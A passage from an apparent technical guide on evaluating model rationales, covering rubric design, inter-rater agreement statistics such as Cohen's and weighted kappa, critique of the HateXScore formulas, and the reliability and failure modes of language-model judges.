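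To avoid this, an evaluator can check both categories against the evidence and their written definitions:

| | Reference category fits | Reference category does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model's category fits | Acceptable alternative | Finding: correct the reference |
| Model's category does not fit | Error | Ask an expert; the taxonomy may have a gap |

A model's disagreement with the reference should count as a "finding" only if the model cites evidence that a reviewer can verify and explains why the reference category fails. Suppose a model disagrees with the NVD on 75 out of 100 vulnerabilities. If about 3 of the 100 reference categories are wrong, an estimate based on Nong and colleagues' figures, then at most about 3 of the 75 disagreements can be findings. Many of the others may be acceptable alternatives, but an evaluator who readily accepted claims that the database was wrong would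 mostly reward mistakes.

When no category fits, for example because an attack is new, the best rationale names the closest category and explains the mismatch. Forcing the model to choose a category would reward it for hiding the mismatch. Safe code and normal traffic have no flaw or attack type to name, so evaluators should mark this dimension "not applicable" for them.

### Technical and social categories

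These checks work best when facts about the case can settle a dispute. For example, a developer can run a program to find out whether it reads or writes outside a block of memory. CWE's maintainer also publishes rules for choosing between entries. The rules do not settle every case, as the many defensible alternatives in the NVD show, but they give experts a common basis for resolving disagreements.

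Whether a reader considers a text propaganda can depend on the reader's politics. Da San Martino and colleagues found in early trials that ordinary annotators were unlikely to call a text propaganda if they shared its views, so they hired professional annotators. Hate speech has a similar problem. A program can match the group named in a rationale against a list of protected groups, but deciding which groups belong on the list is a policy choice.

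Evaluators can still use taxonomy alignment for contested categories if they treat the score only as a measure of how well the model followed a given scheme. They can give the model a written definition, accept more than one category where experts do, and score whether the rationale applies the definition consistently. People who reject the scheme could then accept the score and still disagree with the label.

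## Whether human raters agree

A written definition makes scores comparable only if different raters apply it the same way. Evaluators check this by having at least two people score the same explanations separately, then measuring inter-rater agreement.

### How a manual rating works

A team scoring the faithfulness of explanations of traffic records first has to choose which explanations to score. A random sample from a good model may contain few bad explanations, so it helps to sample separately from groups such as those with correct and incorrect labels. In *Autorubric* (2026), a second round of annotation covered 50 of 100 items, drawn from six groups that ranged from excellent to poor and included edge cases.

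*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) instead chose its sample sizes, 237 and 365 answers, for a 5% margin of error at 95% confidence. That is reasonable for estimating a percentage, but it does not guarantee a precise measure of agreement, which can depend on a few bad explanations.

The team then writes anchors, which describe what earns each score. For faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 2, they might be:

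- 2: The record supports every claim about the traffic.
- 1: The record does not support at least one claim, but the conclusion would stand without it.
- 0: The conclusion depends on a claim that the record does not support.

Anchors also need rules for borderline cases. One rule might be that raters accept an assumption about normal traffic if the model states it as an assumption.

Next, the raters practise on explanations outside the sample. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) trained two psychology graduate students to rate post-traumatic stress disorder from interview transcripts. The students practised on 70 interviews, seeing the patient's own questionnaire score after each rating, and then rated 187 others without seeing the scores. After every 50 transcripts, they discussed their discrepancies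 to keep their standards from drifting, but they did not change earlier ratings.

Raters should not know which model or prompt produced an explanation, and should see the explanations in random order. Hiding the model's answer can also help. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from each piece of reasoning and asked annotators which answer the reasoning supported. Annotators who knew the answer might have read the reasoning more generously.

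Each rater scores alone, and the team calculates agreement before anyone discusses the scores. The team can then settle disagreements by discussing them, taking a majority vote, averaging the scores or asking a senior colleague to decide. Averaging is quick but hides disagreement, since a 0 and a 2 have the same average as two 1s.

### Cohen's kappa

Raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

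kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here are invented scores that reviewers A and B gave to 100 explanations:

| | B scores 0 | B scores 1 | B scores 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scores 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| A scores 1 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| A scores 2 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The reviewers gave the same score to 15 + 15 + 40 = 70 explanations, so observed agreement is 0.70. If each reviewer had used each score just as often but assigned them at random, they would have agreed on 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.38 of the explanations. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.52.

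A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many papers call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these names are only a convention.

### Ordered scores

Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally. A and B never differed by more than one point. If reviewers C and D had the same totals and also agreed on 70 explanations, their kappa would also be 0.52, even if 20 of their 30 disagreements were between a 0 and a 2.

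Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / chance weighted disagreement)

With linear weights on this scale, a two-point disagreement counts as 1 and a one-point disagreement as 0.5. With quadratic weights, a one-point disagreement counts as 0.25. For A and B, the linear calculation is 1 − 0.15 / 0.41 ≈ 0.63.

| | A and B | C and D |
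|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Researchers who report weighted kappa should state which weights they used, because the choice can change how good the agreement looks. In *TADDLE* (2026), two annotators rated 90 peer reviews on a five-point scale. They gave identical scores to 57.8% of the reviews and were within one point on 96.7%. Linear weighted kappa was 0.56 ("moderate"), and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.73 ("substantial").

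Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with chance disagreement, but it works with any number of raters and allows for missing scores. In its version for ordinal scales, the distance between two scores depends on how many of the ratings lie between them. This version suits Zhou and colleagues' ordinal scores better than linear or quadratic weights, which treat the steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 as equal.

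Cronbach's alpha measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together. If one rater always scores exactly a point below the other, alpha is 1 even though they never agree. *Does Rationale Quality Matter?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.69 for two experts who each scored 270 explanations about depression from 0 to 3. The experts evidently ranked the explanations in a fairly similar order, but alpha does not measure how often they gave the same score.

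### When most scores are the same

Kappa can be very low when nearly all the explanations are good. In these invented examples, two reviewers each judge 100 explanations "supported" or "unsupported", and their ten disagreements split evenly:

| Sample | Both "supported" | Both "unsupported" | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
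| Mostly good | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the mostly good sample, each reviewer answers "supported" 95% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5% of the explanations by chance.

Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC, which assumes less chance agreement when scores are skewed. *Baikal* (2026) uses it as the main measure of agreement between two model judges. Their relevance scores were within one point of each other 85% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.13. Skew may not fully explain the low kappa, since the judges gave the same score only 41% of the time.

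For the mostly good sample above, Gwet's coefficient would be 0.89. That seems far too high, given that the reviewers never agreed that any particular explanation was unsupported. If the ratings are meant to find such explanations, kappa is more useful as a warning. It is safest to publish the counts alongside any coefficient and to include enough bad explanations in the sample.

### Claims about PTSD

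Kaliosis and colleagues' study of rationales is a real case of skewed scores. They had language models estimate PTSD severity from recorded interviews with 1,437 people who had responded to the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. To check the reasoning, they took Llama 3.1 70B's rationales for 50 transcripts and had GPT-5 split them into 359 claims. Three trained graduate students, working independently, read every claim alongside the full transcript and the predicted severity score. They answered three questions:

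- Grounding: does the interview support the claim, either directly or by reasonable inference?
- Inference: is the model's inference correct?
- Severity: if the inference is correct, is the severity assessment too low, too high or about right?

| | Grounding | Inference | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that passed by majority vote | 95.3% | 88.6% | Not reported |
| Average agreement between two students | 94.8% | 90.9% | Not reported |
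| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.424 | 0.575 | 0.038 |

The students agreed more often about grounding than about inference, yet alpha is lower for grounding. The published figures imply that only about 5% of individual answers were "not supported", so two students would have agreed about 91% of the time by chance. They agreed 94.8% of the time, which closes less than half the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

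The low alpha reflects real disagreement between the students. Of the 33 claims that at least one student flagged as unsupported, a majority flagged only 13 and, judging from the agreement rate, all three flagged only about 5. For incorrect inferences, the numbers are 68, 41 and about 19. A single reviewer's list of bad claims would therefore have depended a lot on who the reviewer was.

With so few bad claims, a few answers can also change alpha a lot. If the students had withdrawn ten of the "not supported" answers that nobody else shared, alpha for grounding would have risen from 0.42 to about 0.54. Those ten make up fewer than 1% of all their answers.

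Kaliosis and colleagues conclude that the interviews support the large majority of the claims, which is safe because more than 90% of claims drew no objection from anyone. Both agreement coefficients are in the moderate range, so it is generous to describe the agreement as "moderate to substantial".

They dropped the severity question because agreement was close to chance, which they attribute to severity being hard to judge one claim at a time. This is plausible, because a claim that loud noises startle a patient cannot justify a score for the whole interview. The instructions probably made the problem worse, because students had to say whether the score was too high or too low after being told not to judge whether it was correct.

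People can rate severity consistently in other conditions. The two students who had practised on 70 interviews rated whole transcripts, and their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Reasoning in six languages

Ovalle and colleagues studied whether models' reasoning supported their answers to multiple-choice questions in six languages. For a small sample, they translated the reasoning into English where necessary and had two annotators read each piece. The annotators chose the answer the reasoning supported or marked the reasoning inconclusive. They also judged whether it was logically coherent and whether it contained enough information to answer the question.

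The chance column below follows from the published agreement and kappa:

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer selection | 80% | 33% | 0.70 |
| Sufficient information | 79% | 55% | 0.53 |
| Logical coherence | 69.7% | 50% | 0.39 |

The annotators agreed about equally often on answer selection and on sufficiency. Kappa is higher for answer selection because that question had more options, which made chance agreement less likely.

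The coefficient for coherence is close to the 0.424 for grounding in the PTSD study. But Ovalle and colleagues' annotators disagreed about coherence 30% of the time, while pairs of annotators in the PTSD study disagreed about grounding 5% of the time. Coherence seems to be a vague criterion that raters understand differently. The annotators in the PTSD study mostly agreed that claims were grounded, but had trouble agreeing on the exceptions.

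Ovalle and colleagues collected only 72 annotations, and judging by their percentages, about 30 pieces of reasoning probably had two ratings. The 95% interval for the coherence kappa is about 0.1 to 0.7, so the order of the three judgements is plausible but uncertain.

### Why agreement is higher in some studies

Zhou and colleagues' reviewers had kappas above 0.80 on every dimension. This may be because they could compare an explanation with a row of 23 columns, whereas the PTSD annotators had to interpret interviews that averaged about 700 words.

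*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that raters agree less on harder inputs. Three security experts used a rubric to score explanations of the intent of web attacks, and a fourth expert later checked their scores. The intraclass correlation was 0.865 for plain attacks and 0.726 for attacks disguised to evade detection.

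Raters also tend to agree more when a criterion requires little interpretation. Han and colleagues had people make two judgements about the same model responses to flawed arguments. Kappa was 0.921 on which conclusion each part of a response supported, but 0.700 on whether the response explicitly identified the flaw.

A criterion that sounds objective doesn't always produce more agreement than one that sounds subjective. *Autorubric* reports kappas of 0.870 for naturalness, 0.622 for factual accuracy and 0.506 for response length. Part of the difference may come from the statistic, since the naturalness figure uses quadratic weights and the other two are unweighted.

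Shared authorship may also explain the Turku reviewers' agreement. They wrote prompts for the study too, so they may have shared an understanding of the criteria that isn't in the written rubric. But working on the same paper doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, two authors graded answers with written rubrics, and their kappas were only 0.41 and 0.42.

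Agreement can also rise because raters talk to each other. When Sun and colleagues' three experts first applied the rubric for attack intent, their weighted kappas ranged from 0.22 to 0.41. When they rescored the material with stricter anchors, the range rose to 0.53 to 0.65, and after feedback and discussion it reached 0.93 to 0.97. Sun and colleagues rightly do not count the last values as evidence of reliability, but a reader who saw only those would think the rubric was excellent.

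The Turku results alone cannot show which of these accounts is correct. A good test would be to give the written rubric and the same explanations to reviewers who had no part in the study. If their kappas were much lower, the original agreement probably depended on something the rubric leaves out.

### How rubrics fail

Poor agreement is often the rubric's fault. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, had three experts criticise 85 rubrics over four rounds and sorted the problems into eight failure modes. The examples here are invented for traffic explanations:

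| Failure mode | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Raters must interpret a vague term | "The explanation is clear" |
| Non-atomic | One item combines several requirements | One point for citing the packet rate and naming the attack type |
| Ungrounded | Raters lack the facts to check an item | "Correctly judges whether the rate is abnormal", with no normal rate given |
| Misaligned or rigid | An item demands something the task does not | "Recommends a firewall rule" |
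| Missing criteria | No item covers a requirement of the task | Nothing checks the attack type |
| Hackable | A response can gain points without improving | One point for every number cited |
| Low signal | Good and bad responses get similar scores | Items that nearly every explanation meets |
| Redundant | Several items reward the same thing | "Cites evidence" and "refers to the record" |

Qi and colleagues class subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded rubric items as reliability failures because raters score them differently. Raters can still give identical scores when a rubric has any of the other five problems. For example, two people who count the numbers in an explanation will nearly always get the same total, even if none of the numbers matters.

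Zhou and colleagues' taxonomy alignment uses one score for both the category's name and the evidence for it. If a model names a real category without any evidence, one reviewer might give partial credit and another none.

The experts' agreement on the failure modes ranged from a kappa of 0.54 for "non-atomic" to 0.86 for "low signal". These values are rough, since the published percentages suggest that the agreement check covered only about 10 to 15 rubrics. Qi and colleagues also found that human-written rubrics were more often misaligned or rigid than machine-generated ones (63% against 20%) but less often subjective (53% against 87%).

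In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured how much non-atomic items affect scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They split each combined item into equal parts and regraded the same responses. If an item awards six points for mentioning "at least one of" three symptoms, a response that mentions one earns six points before the split and two after it.

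Splitting "at least one of" items lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100 on the affected conversations, depending on the model and grader. Splitting "all of" items raised scores by about 19 points in one test, because responses could earn partial credit. The ranking of six models did not change.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing combined requirements as separate items, which is good advice when each requirement matters separately. But if either of two facts is enough to support a conclusion, an "at least one of" item is correct, and splitting it would penalise a sound explanation for giving only one. They acknowledge that the physicians may have intended the original wording.

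#### Fixing the anchors in advance

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) use a scale from 1 to 5, but for some criteria they describe only scores 1, 3 and 5. They advise teams to write and freeze descriptions for 2 and 4 before scoring, or to use only the three described levels. Raters should not invent the missing descriptions as they go, since two raters would probably invent different ones.

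Jiang and colleagues advise a team that changes an anchor after reading some outputs to keep the original ratings, rescore every affected response, and then test agreement with the frozen rubric on unscored material. Sun and colleagues' experts rescored attacks they had already seen, so their improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the examples.

Jiang and colleagues also separate "not applicable" from "indeterminate". For example, a criterion about changes over time is not applicable to a task that doesn't involve time. If a criterion applies but the rater cannot judge it, the rater records "indeterminate" and gives a reason. Without this rule, some raters might choose a middle score and others might leave the item blank.

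Nobody has yet tested whether raters agree when they use this rubric, and some of its score descriptions overlap. For factual accuracy, a response scores 2 if it contains "plausible but unsupported fabrications" and 3 if its inaccuracies are minor and harmless. A small invented detail that doesn't affect the patient could fit either description. A pilot with a few such cases would expose the problem before formal scoring began.

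### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Raters who agree closely would probably produce similar scores again, but those scores may still not measure the right thing. In Kaliosis and colleagues' study, two raters agreed almost perfectly on severity, but their ratings correlated at only 0.44 with the patients' own questionnaire scores. GPT-5's estimates for the same interviews correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.59.

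The raters may have been right, since patients may have reported symptoms in the questionnaire that they never mentioned aloud. But the raters' agreement with each other could not have revealed the gap, which Kaliosis and colleagues found only because they had a separate measure of severity.

Most explanations come without such a measure, but an evaluator can create one by planting errors. For the traffic task, the evaluator could take sound explanations, change a packet rate in some, replace the attack type in others, and leave the rest unaltered. If two raters give the same high faithfulness score to an explanation with a false packet rate, they agree but have both missed the error that the score is supposed to detect.

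## Scoring rationales automatically

Manual rating is too slow for thousands of explanations, but evaluators can automate it by writing formulas for a program to compute or by having a language model score each explanation against a rubric. Formulas treat every explanation alike but cover only what a program can detect, while a language model can attempt any criterion but judges some of them poorly.

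### HateXScore, a computed score

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, score explanations of why a post is or is not hateful. Their score is the average of four components:

- Hate-type check (HTC) is 1 if the explanation states a conclusion, such as "the text is hateful", and 0 otherwise.
- Quotation faithfulness (QF) measures how much the quoted words affect the model's verdict, from 0 to 1.
- Target-group identification (TGI) is 1 if the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups. The default list comes from the United Nations, and users can substitute a platform's policy or their own list.
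- The consistency check (CC) is 1 if the verdict fits the values of QF and TGI.

QF is a version of the deletion test. The program finds the words that the explanation shares with the post, replaces them with a placeholder, and compares the model's probability that the post is hateful before and after:

QF = |p(original) − p(masked)| if the verdict is "hateful"

QF = 1 − |p(original) − p(masked)| if the verdict is "non-hateful"

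An explanation that quotes nothing, or quotes the entire post, gets a QF of 0. A hateful verdict passes the consistency check if QF is at least 0.3 and TGI is 1. A non-hateful verdict passes if QF is below 0.3 and TGI is 0.

HateXScore = (HTC + QF + TGI + CC) / 4

Suppose a model explains that the invented post "Immigrants are vermin and should leave my street" dehumanises immigrants by calling them "vermin", and concludes that the post is hateful. Masking the shared words lowers the probability of "hateful" from 0.95 to 0.30, so QF is 0.65. The explanation states a conclusion and names a group on the list, so HTC and TGI are both 1. CC is also 1 because QF exceeds 0.3. The total is (1 + 0.65 + 1 + 1) / 4 ≈ 0.91. If masking had lowered the probability only to 0.93, QF would be 0.02, CC would be 0 and the total would be about 0.51.

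#### Accuracy and HateXScore on the same posts

Hu and Lee tested seven models on six datasets with about 16,000 posts in total. Four of the datasets are in English, one is in Chinese and one is in Korean. These are the results for HateCheck, an English set:

| Model | Accuracy | QF | HateXScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 0.927 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
| GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.901 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.853 | 0.156 | 0.551 |
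| Gemma-27B | 0.851 | 0.334 | 0.727 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.838 | 0.554 | 0.783 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.832 | 0.632 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.704 | 0.096 | 0.450 |

Mistral-7B, Gemma-27B, Gemma-9B and Qwen-7B are within about two points of each other on accuracy, but their HateXScores range from 0.551 to 0.800. Mistral-7B always states a conclusion and names a protected group 81% of the time. It loses points mainly because masking the words it quotes barely changes its verdict.

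That is a reason to distrust Mistral-7B's quotations, though QF also depends on how a model expresses confidence. If a model gives a hateful post a probability of 0.6, its QF cannot exceed 0.6 even when it quotes the words that decided its verdict, because the probability can only fall to zero. A model that gives 0.99 can score up to 0.99 with the same quotation.

The scores also depend on the prompt. When Hu and Lee added two worked examples, Mistral-7B's HateXScore on HateCheck rose to 0.734, while LLaMA-8B's fell to 0.539, which took it from second place to last. LLaMA-8B's accuracy also fell, to 0.530. Hu and Lee describe the results with and without examples as broadly consistent, which understates the change in LLaMA-8B's results.

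#### Testing the formulas

For a hateful verdict, QF and TGI fully determine the consistency check (CC), so including CC in the total counts them twice. Hu and Lee accidentally demonstrate this when they replace the quoted phrase in one explanation with an irrelevant one. QF falls from 1 to 0 and CC falls too, so a single defect halves the total. Hu and Lee describe CC as a diagnostic indicator and not an independent part of explanation quality, but they still give it a quarter of the weight.

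For non-hateful verdicts, the printed formulas contradict each other. Suppose a model calls the post "My neighbours are noisy" non-hateful and quotes "noisy". Masking that word moves the probability of "hateful" from 0.05 to 0.08, so QF is 0.97, which is meant to be good. But the consistency check requires a QF below 0.3, so CC is 0:

| Explanation of the non-hateful verdict | HTC | QF | TGI | CC | Total |
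|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes "noisy" | 1 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Quotes nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Quotes "noisy" and mentions a protected group | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |

The explanation without evidence scores slightly higher than the one with a sensible quotation. Hu and Lee probably meant the check to use the change in probability, here 0.03, rather than QF itself. That correction would remove the contradiction, but a non-hateful verdict still could not score above 0.75, because it fails the consistency check if it names a group and loses the TGI point if it doesn't.

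The published results cannot have come from the formulas as printed. On the Korean dataset, GPT-4o averages 0.997 for TGI and 0.980 for CC. Since a non-hateful verdict passes the consistency check only if the explanation names no group, GPT-4o would have had to label at least 97.7% of the posts hateful. Half of the posts are not hateful, so its accuracy could be at most about 52%, but Hu and Lee report 74.1%. Their program may well use a more sensible rule, but anyone who implements the score from the paper will get different numbers.

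The components also have two smaller problems. QF ignores the direction of the change, so it gives quoted words that made a post look less hateful as much credit as words that made it look more hateful. TGI checks the explanation against the list of groups but not against the post, so an explanation that names the wrong group can still pass.

Hu and Lee also give a perfect score, 1 on all four components, to an explanation with a doubtful verdict. The post insults the Ku Klux Klan and includes the phrase "white trash", and the dataset labels it non-hateful. The explanation quotes the phrase, identifies it as a slur against White people, acknowledges that the rest of the post criticises an extremist organisation, and concludes that the post is hateful. None of the components measures whether the phrase attacks White people, as the explanation claims, or the Klan.

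An explanation of why "hate white people" is hateful also gets a perfect score. The dataset again labels the post "non-hateful", but this time that looks like a mistake, so the model deserves credit. However, the explanation quotes the entire post, so QF and CC should be 0 and the total should be 0.5.

#### Agreement with human readers

Three annotators experienced in moderating hate speech read 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, half for hateful cases and half for non-hateful ones. They judged whether each explanation quoted relevant text that influenced the verdict, and whether it named the right group. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.758 for quotations and 0.731 for groups. When Hu and Lee converted the program's scores to pass or fail and added them as a fourth rater, kappa rose slightly, to 0.783 and 0.746. The program evidently agreed with the annotators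 about as well as they agreed with each other.

This supports the score as a measure of what readers find convincing, but does little to validate the causal part of QF, which annotators cannot judge by reading. GPT-4o also had the highest HateXScore on every dataset, so the annotators did not check whether low scores such as Mistral-7B's correspond to bad explanations.

Hu and Lee then examined cases in which the model's verdict contradicted the dataset's label. When the explanation scored above 0.5, annotators sided with the model 74.8% of the time. When it scored 0.5 or less, they sided with the dataset 77.3% of the time. Hu and Lee suggest using the high-scoring cases to find questionable labels, which seems reasonable if a person reviews them.

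It is less certain that annotators were responding to the quality of the reasoning. They read the model's explanation before giving their own verdict, so a fluent explanation could have persuaded them. Hateful verdicts can also score higher than non-hateful ones, so the high-scoring group may consist mostly of posts that only the model called hateful, and the low-scoring group of posts that only the dataset called hateful. Annotators who tended to call posts hateful would then side with the model in the first group and the dataset in the second. Separate figures for hateful and non-hateful verdicts would show whether this happened.

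Evaluators using HateXScore should probably report QF and TGI separately, record the direction of the change in probability, and drop the average. HTC is useful as a format check, since LLaMA-8B's HTC on the English datasets fell to about 0.8 when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, every model scored at least 0.995 on those datasets, so HTC added about 0.25 to every model's average.

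### Safeguards for model judges

HateXScore's formulas can't detect a bad inference, so a person or model has to read the argument to score it. Model judges do this reasonably well when each question is narrow. For *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several models decided whether responses to 101 professional tasks met each criterion in an expert-written rubric. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other (average kappa of 0.605, compared with 0.589).

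Weaker models are much less reliable judges. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) contains 2,458 rubric checks with human labels, drawn from research reports and coding tasks. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy was 91.4% in one domain and 89.4% in the other. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 61.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

#### One criterion at a time

When a judge scores several criteria together, its score on one may affect its score on another, just as a human reader's general impression can affect each score. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for model judges, avoids it by making a separate request for each criterion and each judge. With the four-part rubric and three judges, one explanation takes 12 requests, so 1,000 explanations take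 12,000. Each reply must include a reason for the score, which a reviewer can inspect, but that reason may be no more faithful than the rationale being judged.

The framework can also shuffle the order of the answer options, show the judge scored examples, and combine several judges' votes. *Autorubric* tests these measures on 80 synthetic chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Removing either the shuffling or the examples changed each judge's accuracy by less than five percentage points, and sometimes raised it. The choice of judge mattered far more. Gemini 3 Flash matched 60.4% of the reference labels exactly, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. A majority vote of all three matched 57.1%, which was worse than Gemini alone.

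#### Locked rubrics and verified quotations

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, address the risk that a judge interprets the same rubric differently from one text to the next. Their system, Rulers, works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist with score descriptions and rules for evidence. The system then locks the checklist and stores a hash, a short code that reveals any later change.
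2. The judge gives each checklist item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites supporting passages. A program checks the citations against the text.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have scored, converts the judge's results to the human scale.

Suppose the checklist for evidence grounding has four items, and the judge scores an explanation 2, 2, 1 and 0 on them. The total is 5 out of 8, or 0.625. On a scale from 0 to 2, that becomes 1.25, which rounds to 1 before the third stage adjusts it.

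Hong and colleagues tested Rulers on essays, summaries and descriptions of structured data. The table shows how closely the scores agreed with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the middle column, the judge simply assigned a score, and the researchers then applied the same conversion to the human scale.

| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, converted | Rulers |
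|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The conversion accounts for about a third of the gain on both kinds of essay and more than half on the other texts. Most of the rest presumably comes from the checklist. The contribution of the quotations is uncertain, because removing the evidence stage lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05, and the standard errors without it were 0.02 to 0.04. A better reason to require quotations is that they let a person who doubts a score find the passage behind it.

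Hong and colleagues did not test Rulers on rationales for classifications. Finding the judge's quotation in the explanation proves only that the explanation contains those words, not that they are true. To score input faithfulness, the judge would also have to quote the part of the traffic record that supports the claim, and the program would have to check both quotations.

A score can also be wrong even when the quotation given with it has been verified, just as a rationale can quote a record accurately and draw the wrong conclusion. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a checklist made from a vague rubric will probably be vague too.

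#### Letting the judge abstain

*Autorubric* lets a judge abstain when it cannot assess a criterion. The evaluator chooses in advance whether to skip these criteria, count them as zero or give partial credit. Suppose an explanation meets two of four equally weighted criteria, fails one, and the judge abstains on the last. Skipping the last criterion gives a score of 2/3 ≈ 0.67, while counting it as zero gives 2/4 = 0.50.

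Skipping a criterion is fairer when the judge lacks information, such as the normal level of traffic on a network. But it can reward vagueness, because a judge might skip the accuracy of evidence when an explanation cites none, and the explanation would lose no points. The instructions should therefore score missing evidence as zero for grounding and allow skipping only when the judge was not given the necessary facts. A person can then review the skipped cases.

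### How model judges fail

A model judge's accuracy depends heavily on who wrote its rubric. In *RubricBench* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy as a judge was 40.2% without a rubric, 46.7% with model-generated rubrics and 73.4% with human-written ones. The gap was widest on safety questions, where accuracy was about 25% to 30% with generated rubrics and above 90% with human ones. Even with human rubrics, the best judges levelled off at around 85% overall. Expert time is well spent on writing rubrics, since a team needs only one per task.

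Some judges hardly use the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of each criterion while keeping the response the same, which should reverse the verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs when Gemma was the judge and 32.2% when LLaMA was. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria and may have gotten some wrong, but probably not most. An evaluator can easily run the same test, for example by changing "cites the packet rate" to "does not cite the packet rate".

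Judges also miss omissions. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges pairs of answers, one sound and one with a planted error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on 139 hard pairs, 76.3%, but when the error was the omission of an important qualification, it chose the sound answer only 36.7% of the time, worse than guessing. Llama 3.3 70B was the best judge on omissions, at 56.7%, although it ranked fifth overall. Only 30 of the pairs contained omissions, so the judges' ranking on omissions is uncertain, but none of them did well. This is another reason to list the important evidence in the rubric.

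The order and length of answers also affect judges. GPT-4o chose the right answer in 59.7% of these trials, but it did so in both answer orders for only 51.1% of the pairs. On a separate set of 245 difficult pairs, Li and colleagues padded the wrong answer to about twice its length. GPT-4o picked the right answer both with and without the padding in 20.4% of cases, compared with 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That set exaggerates the problem because Li and colleagues chose pairs that at least one of the judges had got wrong. Scoring one explanation at a time avoids the order problem, but judges can still favor longer explanations.

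A judge can also reach a correct verdict without a sound reason. On the same 245 pairs, GPT-4o-mini gave both a correct verdict and a reason that supported it only about 20% of the time. Evaluators validating a judge should read a sample of its reasons as well as count its correct scores.

#### Recovering the label from the explanation

An explanation can point clearly to a label while having little to do with the text, so scoring explanations by whether a model can infer the label from them may miss poor ones. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both label recovery and overall acceptability for a system that explains why a request or reply is safe or unsafe. When the explanation writer was given only the safety model's internal states, without the conversation, the share of acceptable explanations fell from 86.5% to 38.1%, but F1 for recovering the label fell only from 83.9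 to 81.4. The judge that recovered the labels could also see the conversation, so it may sometimes have ignored the explanation.

The acceptability scores seem sound, since the judge, Qwen3.5-27B, agreed with human readers on 94.8% of 386 explanations. If about 87% of those were acceptable, as in the full results, chance agreement would be about 77% and kappa would be roughly 0.77. That is good agreement on a single broad question about short explanations.

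#### Judges and physicians

*CLEXEVAL* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with expert readers. It uses 40 cases of rare disease, each written in five versions, from the full case to one without most of the important clues. Two models diagnosed every version and explained their reasoning. Two physicians and two senior medical interns then gave 5,600 scores on seven dimensions, such as the precision of the diagnosis and the quality of the differential reasoning (weighing other diseases that could explain the symptoms).

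The researchers gave four model judges 142 failures, which the experts had scored at 0.25 or less out of 1. Each judge received the case, the rubric, the full answer and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

| Judge | Failures with valid scores | Failures approved |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model | 138 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
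| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |

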